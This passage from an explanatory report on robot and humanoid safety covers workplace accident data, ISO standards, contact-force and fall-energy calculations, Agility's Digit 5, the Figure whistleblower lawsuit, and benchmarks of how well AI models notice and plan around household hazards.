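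Without data on hours, we also cannot tell how much riskier one task is than another. Maintenance accounts for at least 24 of the 41 deaths. If it took up 5% of the time that people spent near robots, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of anything else. If it took up 20%, it would be about six times as deadly. Employers could easily collect these hours, for example by logging each time someone opens a cell door and why.

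Suresh and colleagues found that claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and they suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but claims would also fall if fewer people worked near robots or if more large employers left the state system to insure themselves. The team also classed 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. They inferred this label from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and it covers applications such as welding and material handling, so the light, force-limited arms sold for collaborative work did not necessarily cause three quarters of the injuries.

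Figures from South Korea come slightly closer to a comparison of risk. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturing had 96% of the accidents and 89% of the industrial robots, so the accidents happened roughly where the robots were. Warehouses and shops are about to install many more robots and may therefore have more accidents.

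A much-publicised injury at Tesla's factory in Texas follows the same pattern as the deaths. It happened in 2021, and the press reported it in late 2023. According to witnesses, an engineer was working on software for robots that handled aluminium car parts. Two of the robots were off for maintenance, but a third was still on, and it pinned him against a surface and cut him with its gripper. Elon Musk replied that the machine was an ordinary industrial arm and had nothing to do with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. The case is therefore evidence of the need to shut off every machine in an area before anyone enters, not of how an AI model chooses its actions.

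### What a workplace has and a home lacks

Lockout is the most useful protection against unexpected start-up. A worker switches off the machine's energy supply, puts a padlock on the switch, keeps the key, and tries the controls to check that nothing moves. Layne describes several deaths that investigators examined closely, and in all of them the robot still had power because nobody had shut it down or locked it out properly. Hardly anyone would lock out a robot at home before removing an object from its hand.

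A workplace can also control who comes near. ISO's standards for mobile robots define an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes or restricts the public, so an assessor can usually leave out toddlers and house guests. Painted lines, separate walkways and one-way aisles show the remaining people where to expect a machine, whereas at home the family and the robot share the same hallway.

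Employers can require training, but it doesn't always prevent accidents. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* reports that the man who died in 1984 had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. Temporary workers may have had much less training. In Ohio, 98 of the claims, about 9% of the total, came from agency staff working in manufacturing. Assessors who assume that operators are trained should therefore check whether this is true on every shift, including nights.

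Finally, a workplace has an employer who is responsible for the whole site and can stop a production line, keep a record of near misses and make the robot's supplier talk to the forklift's supplier. A family that buys a robot gets a manual and perhaps a support line, but nobody in the house has the job of tracking near misses, such as the robot repeatedly leaving mugs within a child's reach.

### When the robot leaves its cell

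A fence and a gate switch protect people even when a vision-language-action (VLA) model makes a robot arm swing the wrong way, and they don't depend on a camera recognising anyone. Once a mobile robot leaves the fenced area, it has to detect people itself.

Older robots could injure someone and keep working without detecting it. Layne dates the first US robot death to 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker. The arm kept running, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes.

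In the OSHA reports, stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs. A scanner near the floor may detect a person's legs from across the aisle but miss a hand reaching in from above. One Ohio worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for its safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand. A humanoid could cause both kinds of injury because it moves along aisles and has hands that can trap fingers.

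Lockout is also harder with mobile robots. A technician can isolate a fixed arm from power by padlocking its wall switch, but a mobile robot carries its own battery and may have stopped in the middle of an aisle. A robot that has to balance will fall if it is switched off while standing, so the lockout procedure has to begin by getting it to sit or hanging it from a frame.

The assessor also can't rely on a fixed layout. A robot cell changes little from day to day, but a warehouse aisle may have a new pallet, a wet floor or a contractor on a ladder. The definition of the operating domain has to specify which of these the robot can handle and what it does when it meets one it can't.

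### ISO 10218 and its US counterpart

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots, and The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that took nearly eight years. Part 1, which is for robot makers, now states requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition often left implied. It also sorts robots into new classes, each with its own safety functions and test methods, and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could make the robot dangerous.

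Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, guards and other machines for a particular job. The integrator has to assess the whole application. The revised standard includes ISO's formerly separate guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand, as well as the rules for collaborative work and their limits on contact.

The user is usually the employer. Suresh and colleagues say the employer's share of the responsibility is to evaluate hazards, put protective measures in place and monitor for new risks. ISO 10218 also requires someone to check background noise, because workers may not hear a warning beep over machinery such as presses.

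The US counterpart is R15.06, published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body. The 2012 edition followed ISO 10218. When the revised ISO 10218 came out in February 2025, A3 was preparing to adopt it as the next R15.06, due later that year, and Canada was also preparing to adopt it. A maker or integrator can therefore work to nearly the same text in all three places.

Suppose a robot arm passes plastic covers to a worker. The maker shows that the arm's speed limit is reliable enough. The integrator chooses a gripper that can't trap a finger and checks the edges of the covers. The employer trains the worker and calls the integrator back when the factory switches to steel covers, because steel could cut someone even at the same speed. With an embodied agent, a supervisor can make that switch with one spoken sentence, and nobody calls the integrator. The employer could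 prevent this by having the robot refuse any task or object outside a list the integrator has assessed.

A humanoid's arms could meet ISO 10218 even though the standard doesn't cover its legs. In a comment under The Robot Report's article, a reader named Akshay Chalana quotes the standard's new definition of an industrial robot, which includes arms on a mobile platform, and points out that the standard leaves out the hazards of moving around.

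### Why balancing robots needed their own project

A dynamically stable robot stays upright only while it is powered and actively balancing. Cutting the power, which makes most machines safer, may therefore cause it to fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect.

No existing standard covered mobile robots that actively balance in factories and warehouses. BSI's proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, lists the gaps. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

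The new project, ISO 25785-1, won approval in May 2025. The standard will cover robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Its drafters defined this group by the need to balance because they struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. A separate ISO project, 26058-1, is for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance. That project had reached only a working draft.

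ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the project as a committee draft, which means national experts are commenting on the text before ISO's member countries hold a formal vote. The target of May 2028 allows three years from approval, which the A3 official who spoke to ZDNet Korea called fast for a standard.

Even then, the standard will leave a lot for the assessor to judge. It excludes robots whose travel is entirely under a person's remote control, and the hazards of loads such as molten metal or acid. It also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on integrating the robot into a particular job. A company that installs a humanoid in 2028 may therefore have a standard for how the robot balances before it has one for how the robot should share an aisle with forklifts.

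### Agility's Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the barriers that surround earlier models. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, gives the commercial reason in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). He says a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each one needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20, presumably in feet.

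Agility's robot weighs 129 kilograms, stands 1.81 metres tall and can repeatedly lift about 23 kilograms. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Agility says it will protect people by using AI software and several sensors to look for anyone nearby. The robot can then walk around the person, stop or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close.

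Sitting down is a sensible way to make a fall less dangerous, because the robot has less far to fall, but it takes time. If Digit 5 needed two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres before it finished. The robot would have to detect people from more than 3.2 metres away, including those coming round the end of a rack. Agility would need to publish the actual sitting time and detection distance before anyone could check whether the robot can do this.

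Detection also seems to be the part of the safety function that uses AI. A separate controller can reliably stop the robot for a person only if it receives a signal that someone is there. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the robot uses a few kinds of vision-based sensor but declines to name them. An assessor would want to know how often the system misses someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or half hidden by a pallet.

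All of these are the company's claims. Velagapudi describes the robot's computing hardware as part of a safety case that Agility is still building, and the company expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. Neither is independent certification of this robot, and the launch coverage mentions none. The *agility robotics* page on Deploid, a robot directory, lists a November 2025 news headline about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval" for Agility. Whatever that approval covered, it came ten months before the company unveiled Digit 5. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, which gives it useful knowledge of the requirements but doesn't show that its robot meets them.

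Agility has also delayed its release. In March 2026 it said it was on track to deliver the first "cooperatively safe" humanoid that year, but it now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of 2027. Both dates are before the target date for the standard, so early customers will have to judge the robot by Agility's own safety case and whatever independent tests they can obtain. Digit's 65,000 hours of operation will help them judge how often it breaks down, but the robots were behind barriers, so those hours are very weak evidence of what happens when a person walks up to one.

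## How hard may a robot press, strike or fall on a person?

A robot that works near people will sometimes touch them, so an assessor has to decide beforehand how hard it may do so. The limit depends on which part of the body the robot hits, the shape of the robot's surface and whether the person can move away. If the robot balances on two legs, the assessor also has to consider falls, which can release several hundred times as much energy as a permissible blow from its arm.

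### Clamping and striking

If a robot's forearm swings into a woman's shoulder in the middle of a room, she rocks backwards, and the force peaks and drops within a fraction of a second. Engineers call this transient contact. If her back is against a wall, she can't move away and the motors can keep pushing. Engineers call this quasi-static contact, or clamping, and usually put the boundary between the two at about half a second.

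The harm from a strike depends mostly on the robot's speed and moving mass. Even a very slow robot can crush someone, because the harm from clamping depends on how hard the motors can push and how soon the robot lets go. A protective stop that locks the joints may leave a person pinned, so the assessor should check that a bystander can push the robot's arm away after a stop.

### Where the limits come from

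ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people, set limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes these limits. The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, gradually raised the pressure and noted when each person began to feel pain. Pain is a practical threshold because volunteers can consent to feeling it briefly, while it would be unethical to push them hard enough to break a rib.

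Accounts of the specification usually say that each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds recorded at that point on the body. If so, three quarters of the readings were below the limit, and most of the volunteers would already have felt some pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of published injury research that aimed to rule out anything worse than a bruise. For most body regions, the limit for a strike is twice that for clamping, because studies suggested that people tolerate at least twice as much force in a brief contact.

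The commonly quoted limits for the chest are 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for a strike. Makers should take the figures for a real robot from the current standard, because secondhand tables may contain errors or leave out conditions.

Force and pressure need separate limits because the same push can be harmless or painful depending on the area of contact. If a robot presses on someone's breastbone with 140 newtons through a soft palm of 50 square centimetres, the pressure is 2.8 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses equally hard with the corner of a tray, over one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre, above the limit of 120 usually quoted for the breastbone. The robot's arm therefore has to be tested with the objects it will carry.

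Testers can check contact forces without hitting anyone. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes a prototype device that yields like different parts of the body and measures static and dynamic forces when a robot hits it. The assessor should run such a test at the most dangerous point of the robot's movement, with its heaviest load and hardest tool. A device for one body region can't show whether the person would fall over, so a whole-body dummy would be useful too. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, outline such a dummy for robot collisions, but collaborators were still being sought.

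### People and robots the limits don't cover

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the limits were meant for workplaces. Children have smaller bodies and softer bones, and a toddler's head may be level with a robot's hand. An older woman with osteoporosis could break a rib at a force that would only bruise a younger woman. Someone taking blood thinners may bleed badly from a bruise. Pain is a poor warning for a person with nerve damage, who may not feel it, or with dementia, who may not be able to say that it hurts.

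Applying one safety factor to the adult limits cannot correct for these differences. A maker could halve every limit for a home with children, but without injury data for children, the maker would be guessing whether half was low enough. Keeping the robot's arms still while a small child is within reach is easier to defend.

The face and throat need separate treatment even for healthy adults. A finger can injure an eye with very little force, and pressure on the larynx can block breathing. The quoted clamping limit for the face is 65 newtons, and the specification does not allow more force for a brief strike to the face or skull. ISO/TS 15066 tells designers to prevent contact with these areas wherever reasonably practicable. A fixed arm on a workbench can often stay below shoulder height, but this is much harder for a humanoid that reaches into cupboards, and staying low would not protect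 the face of a child sitting on the floor.

The specification's limits are also meant for arms on fixed or statically stable bases, according to a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the group says that the right contact limits for humanoids are "completely unknown". A humanoid can touch someone with several parts at once, such as a forearm and a knee, which spreads the force in ways nobody has studied.

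Prather and Keller add that the limits apply to purposeful collaboration, such as handing over a part. An unexpected knock from a passing robot is a different risk because the person hasn't braced for it and may be on a stepladder. Citing the force table is therefore a useful start, but a humanoid maker still has to assess accidental contact separately.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit is hard for a robot to use directly because the robot can measure the force only after it has hit someone. Designers can instead convert the limit into a maximum speed.

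When the arm strikes a chest, the chest gives way roughly like a spring. Let k be its stiffness, the force needed to compress it by a given distance. If the force peaks at F, the energy stored in the chest is F²/2k. That energy comes from the relative motion of the robot and the person, which is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet and μ is their combined effective mass:

1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

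Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For a strike on the chest, the commonly quoted inputs are a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. The body mass is less than the person's full weight because the limbs don't all move with the chest. For the robot, designers typically count half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 4-kilogram load therefore has an effective mass of 12 kilograms.

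The combined effective mass is then 40 × 12 / 52, or 9.2 kilograms. The stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre. The speed limit is therefore 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres a second, which is well below walking pace.

The robot's mass makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

| What hits the chest | Robot's effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| A very light arm | 3 kg | 1.06 m/s |
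| The arm in the example | 12 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| The same arm with 10 kg more to carry | 22 kg | 0.47 m/s |
| A whole humanoid walking into someone | 66 kg | 0.35 m/s |

The last row uses the average mass of current humanoids, which Prather and Keller give as 66 kilograms, and assumes that all of it contributes to the impact. Some joints would give way and soften the impact, but a humanoid whose arms move slowly enough to meet the limit may still exceed it by walking at a normal pace. The third row shows why a robot needs to weigh what it picks up. A speed limit that was right for an empty hand is too high once the hand holds a full crate.

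The formula can mislead when the person is small, because it leaves out the risk that the robot will knock them onto something else, such as the edge of a table. If a child's chest had an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the same stiffness as an adult's and half the force limit, the permissible speed would be about 0.38 metres a second. That is more than half the adult figure, because a lighter body moves away more easily and so takes a lower peak force.

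The calculation doesn't cover clamping either, because the motors add energy after the first contact. If a chest is pressed against a wall and has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches the 140-newton limit after 5.6 millimetres of compression. A robot hand moving at 0.25 metres a second covers that distance in 22 milliseconds. If the robot took 100 milliseconds to react and its motors were strong enough, the force would pass 600 newtons. Padding slows the rise in force a little. A cap on motor force is more dependable, since it works even if the robot never detects the person.

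### Stopping before contact

A robot that is too heavy or fast to touch people safely has to stop before anyone reaches it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. A simplified version of the usual formula gives the distance at which the robot must react:

S = v(person) × (reaction time + braking time) + v(robot) × reaction time + braking distance + margin

The person keeps walking the whole time. The robot continues at full speed until it reacts, then slows down. The margin covers sensor errors and how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

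Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, a common assumption in machine safety, towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The robot brakes in half a second over 0.25 metres, and the margin is 0.3 metres. The distance then depends on how quickly the robot reacts:

| Reaction time | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.61 m |
| 0.3 s | 2.13 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.65 m |
| 1.0 s | 3.95 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from a person. A simple laser scanner wired to a safety controller may react in about a tenth of a second. If the stop had to wait for a vision-language-action (VLA) model to finish a one-second chunk of movement, the robot would need nearly four metres, which few homes have room for. If a child runs towards it at 3 metres a second, even the fastest-reacting robot needs 2.45 metres instead of 1.61.

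The formula assumes that the robot detects the person. Prather and Keller complain that existing requirements for collaborative robots do not set a target success rate for identifying people nearby. A maker could therefore calculate the distance to the centimetre and still use a camera that misses one person in fifty.

A humanoid needs even more room because it may fall after it has stopped. Purely as an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction it is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground and stay almost motionless, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

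The average humanoid in the data is 1.63 metres tall, so its fall zone would cover about 8.3 square metres, the size of a small bedroom. If the robot has to be still before anyone enters the zone, the distance from the braking calculation must be added to the zone's radius. With the fastest reaction time in the table, the robot would have to react when a person is about 3.2 metres away. That would be feasible in a wide warehouse aisle but not in a home hallway.

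### Why cutting the power makes a robot fall

A standing humanoid keeps its centre of mass (the average position of its weight) above its feet by making small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips many times a second. If the power fails, the corrections stop, and a robot without joint brakes folds at the knees and slumps. If brakes lock the joints, the robot goes rigid and may stay up if both feet are flat on the floor. In the middle of a step, though, a locked robot usually topples, because its centre of mass is ahead of or beside the foot it is standing on.

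A robot that starts to fall topples quickly, because gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans. A rigid body 1.8 metres tall that starts out leaning two degrees hits the floor in about 1.6 seconds. An adult who is watching could step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame probably couldn't.

The energy in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For a 65-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, that is 65 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 570 joules. In the chest example, the blow at the limit stored 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules, so the fall has roughly 360 times as much energy. Most of it would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but even 1% going into a person's chest would be more than three times the energy of the permitted blow.

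A falling robot can be modelled as a uniform rigid rod of length L that pivots at its feet. As it falls, its potential energy, mgL/2, turns into rotation, and its head reaches the floor at a speed of √(3gL). For a robot 1.8 metres tall, that is about 7.3 metres a second, or 26 kilometres an hour. An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.9 metres a second. When the robot has tipped to 45 degrees, its head is at about the height of an adult's chest and already moving at 3.9 metres a second. These figures describe a bad case, since a robot that buckles at the knees would hit more slowly.

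The energy of a fall from a given height is proportional to the robot's mass. If the centre of mass of Agility's 129-kilogram Digit 5 is also at 0.9 metres, a fall from standing would release about 1,140 joules. That helps to explain why Agility has the robot sit down when someone comes too close.

### Making a fall less dangerous

A controlled crouch lowers the centre of mass before the power goes off. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 metres would reduce the 65-kilogram robot's potential energy from 570 to about 255 joules. But the crouch needs working motors, sensors and a battery, any of which may have failed. A maker could add dampers that let the knees fold slowly without power. The robot also needs space to crouch, and its bending knees could hit the person the crouch is meant to protect.

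A base with enough wheels to stand without balancing removes the problem more thoroughly. With a heavy battery near the floor, it stays upright when someone cuts the power. It can still tip if it brakes hard while holding a heavy box high up, or if a wheel drops off a kerb. It also can't climb stairs, though many homes and most warehouse floors don't require that.

Lower mass reduces the energy of a fall but hardly changes its speed. At 35 kilograms, a robot of the same shape would fall with about 310 joules instead of 570, but its head would still reach 7.3 metres a second. Making the robot shorter reduces both. A lighter, shorter robot also has less strength and reach, so it may be unable to help an adult out of a chair.

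An exclusion zone protects people whatever the robot weighs, but only while they stay outside it. It suits a warehouse aisle where staff can wait for the robot to pass, but not a kitchen, and it rules out tasks such as steadying an older man on his way to the bathroom.

| Remedy | Works without power? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled crouch | No, unless dampers lower it | Takes time and depends on parts that may have failed |
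| Wheeled base | Yes | Can still tip, and can't use stairs |
| Lower mass | Yes | The head still hits at high speed |
| Exclusion zone | Yes, if people are already outside it | Leaves no room for close work or small rooms |

Prather and Keller also list soft contact points, airbags and overhead gantries that could catch a robot in a hazardous area. They say every current humanoid except those from 1X and Clone has a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, so padding looks like an easy improvement.

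For a single-storey home, a light robot on a stable wheeled base is the easiest to justify, because its safety doesn't depend on crouching successfully. A maker that chooses legs should explain why the robot needs them and show what happens if the power fails mid-step.

### The IEEE group's stability tests

Buyers can't yet ask for a standard balance certificate. When Prather and Keller published their report in September 2025, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids, although ASTM International, another standards organisation, had a group working on legged robots. The IEEE group proposed six kinds of test as examples for a robot that picks up and moves loads in a factory:

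| Test | What the robot does | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while testers push and pull it | Largest push it withstands, sway, recovery time |
| Walking | Crosses different ground and avoids obstacles | Speed, variation in its steps, stumbles and falls |
| Load carrying | Moves loads of different weights and shapes | Largest load, fall rate with a load |
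| Manipulation | Picks, places or assembles objects without losing balance | Accuracy, forces, margin of stability |
| Fall recovery | Recovers or reaches a safe pose after testers destabilise it | Success rate, impact forces, final pose |
| Human interaction | Hands objects to a person or guides them | Forces, stability, comfort and safety ratings |

The fall recovery test is probably the most useful for judging the danger to people, because it measures how hard the robot lands. The walking test could mislead a buyer, because a robot that fell only once in a thousand walks would still fall about once a week if it did a thousand such walks a week. The fall rate also doesn't show whether anyone would be near enough to be hurt.

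The group leaves users to set pass marks that suit their application, so a robot in a public square would have to withstand stronger pushes than one among trained staff. It also admits that there are far more possible combinations of conditions than anyone could test. For example, a robot might pass on a slope and pass with a heavy box but fall when it carries the box down the slope. No one has shown that good results in these tests predict good results at work.

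Partly for that reason, the group wants measures of stability that a robot can monitor while it works. One existing measure is the capture point, where a robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model, this point is ahead of the centre of mass by the robot's speed times √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre a second and a height of 0.9 metres, that is about 30 centimetres. If a toy or a child's foot is on that spot, the robot must either tread on it or risk falling. A controller that predicts the conflict a few steps ahead can slow the robot down first. Prather and Keller point out that most measures, including the capture point, describe only the present moment, and want future standards to require some prediction.

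Balance also fits poorly into performance levels, which are based on dangerous failures per hour. That measure suits a relay that wears out at random, but a robot can fall with every part working if someone pushes it too hard on a wet floor. The group therefore recommends expressing balance as a success rate under stated conditions, and borrowing from ISO 21448, a vehicle standard that covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. The ISO project for balancing robots, due in 2028, may settle how to do that for factories. Until then, an assessor should ask for the success rate, the number of trials and a description of each fall.

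### The impact tests in the Figure lawsuit

Makers of humanoid robots rarely publish how hard their machines can hit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, made the most specific public claims in a lawsuit against the company. He filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

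Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint, in which Gruendel says he ran impact tests in July 2025 where the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

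Gruendel also alleges that he pushed for an emergency stop to protect staff, and that Figure first cooperated and then largely abandoned the effort. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* identifies the robot in the impact tests as the Figure 02 and reports a claim that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the law firm DDG.

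Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He wants damages and a jury trial. Press coverage from late 2025 mentions no ruling, settlement or counterclaim, and the current state of the case is unclear.

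The press accounts leave out details an assessor would need to interpret the measurements, even if the measurements are accurate. Twenty times the threshold of pain is 5,600 newtons if Gruendel used the 280-newton limit for a strike on the chest, but 2,600 if he used the 130 newtons commonly quoted for the forehead. The accounts also don't give the speed of the arm, the shape of the surface that hit the sensor or the limits active in the software. A test of the strongest blow the motors can deliver doesn't show how hard the robot hits in normal use, but it matters a great deal if only software prevents such a blow.

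The tests also involved the Figure 02, while Figure's home robot, the Figure 03, has padded limbs. Padding may spread a blow and lower its peak force, but a buyer would still need to know how fast the new arm can move and what stops it after a malfunction. Figure could answer much of this by publishing impact measurements for the Figure 03 that state the body region, speed and contact surface for each impact. Buyers can reasonably ask any maker for the same records.

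## Do the models that drive robots recognise danger and act on it?

Limits on speed and force can keep a robot's body from injuring people, but they won't stop it from giving hot coffee to a toddler. Preventing that depends on several abilities of the AI models that drive the robot. Suppose a father asks a robot for his coffee while his daughter plays on the rug. The robot has to notice that the coffee is hot and that a small child is close by. It has to choose a safe plan, such as handing him the mug instead of leaving it on a low table, and carry out that plan without spilling the coffee. If the girl runs up halfway through, the robot has to stop or ask her father to move her.

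Researchers test these abilities mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed answers. The best models are good at noticing hazards in written descriptions but worse at planning around them. The vision-language-action models (VLAs) that move a robot's arm may carry out a dangerous instruction almost as readily as a harmless one.

### Noticing a hazard

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark starts from short reports of injuries treated in US emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used AI models to turn such reports into 319 written scenes, each with an action a robot might take, such as telling the grandmother. Five people answered multiple-choice questions about each scene, and the researchers dropped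 the scenes on which the five disagreed.

The leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effects of an action, with top scores of 74% for judging how it would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. A robot needs these predictions to choose between actions. It may also need a smaller, faster model that can run on board, but GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the injury.

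The models did worse on video than on text. The benchmark includes 287 generated clips of five to ten seconds, 94 of which show a realistic injury. The accuracy gap between text and video was 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, which is longer than a mug takes to fall from a table to the floor (about 0.4 seconds).

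A model could also act as a monitor that watches the robot and raises an alarm. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, tested this with 438 simulated or generated clips of household robots doing something unsafe. For each clip, they marked when the danger became visible and when it became too late to intervene. This is how three of the models did:

| Model | Raised an alarm | Alarm came before any visible danger | Alarm came in time to help |
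|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the 438 clips. Claude's detection rate was 93.6%, but most of its alarms came before anything had started to go wrong. Every clip contained a hazard, so a monitor that sounded the alarm at the start of each one would have a perfect detection rate. The test therefore can't show how often a monitor would interrupt safe work, but the early alarms suggest that this would happen often.

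Pu and colleagues also built their own monitor, in which a small model runs constantly and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. The monitor took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, which is far too slow to replace a protective stop. It could still be useful for slower dangers, such as a pan left on a hot hob.

### Planning around a hazard

A robot can recognise the dangers in a kitchen and still make a dangerous plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tested nine language models on written descriptions of household rooms, so that errors in visual perception couldn't explain their mistakes. The models first judged whether each of 1,000 single actions was safe, and half of them were. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe when the burner is cold but not when it is hot.

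The models then planned 243 longer tasks in rooms with an average of 12 possible hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, a model might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid an expired potato and switch everything off afterwards. A text-based simulator ran each plan and checked for hazards during the task and at the end.

Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe single actions, but without safety guidance only 37.4% of its plans were free of hazards. With examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise, this rose to 84.8%. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy on single actions, but with the same help only 50.8% of its plans were free of hazards, and 30.6% were both safe and successful.

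Part of this drop occurs because each additional hazard gives a model another chance to fail. Qwen3-32B identified 91.8% of the unsafe single actions. If it had the same chance of handling each of 12 hazards, it would handle all of them about 36% of the time, fairly close to its actual 28.0% without guidance. The same calculation for Gemini gives 91%, far above its actual 37.4%. Although the calculation is rough, because a plan needn't meet every hazard in the room, it suggests that Gemini often recognised an action as unsafe when asked about it but didn't take this into account when planning.

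An unsafe plan wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone, because the simulator counts an open cupboard as a hazard. Still, in 62% of the unsafe tasks in Gemini's revised plans, the only problem was the condition of the room afterwards. An assessor should therefore inspect the kitchen once the robot has finished, as well as watch it work.

A weak planner can also look safe because it completes few tasks and so has fewer chances to create a hazard. Without guidance, the small model Qwen3-4B had the same share of hazard-free plans as Gemini, 37.4%, but it completed only 30.0% of its tasks, compared with Gemini's 93.4%.

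Asking a model to check its own plan had mixed results. For GPT-5-mini, self-checking raised the share of hazard-free plans from 60.9% to 70.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, and the share that were both safe and complete fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.

Robots also have to plan within their own physical limits. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, each of 164 generated images comes with a rule, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and the model points to the objects it may handle. Pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. The 2025 models that Jindal and colleagues compared had violation rates from 38.6% to 75%. The leading models made more mistakes with rules about the robot's gripper than with any other kind of rule.

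A model can identify a danger and still choose it. In one published example, the rule banned touching anything hot from friction, and the image showed a smoking rope. The model's written reasoning correctly identified the hot section as the part to avoid, but the model pointed to that section as its answer because it had misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule.

Google DeepMind then gave one of its embodied reasoning models extra training on 200 images with rules, and its violation rate fell below that of every other model in the comparison. The training images came from the same process as the test images, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen. A model that pointed to nothing would never break a rule, so Jindal and colleagues also checked how accurately the retrained model pointed to objects and found no significant change.

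For a weight limit, a force sensor in the robot's wrist is more reliable than a model's guess from a picture.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

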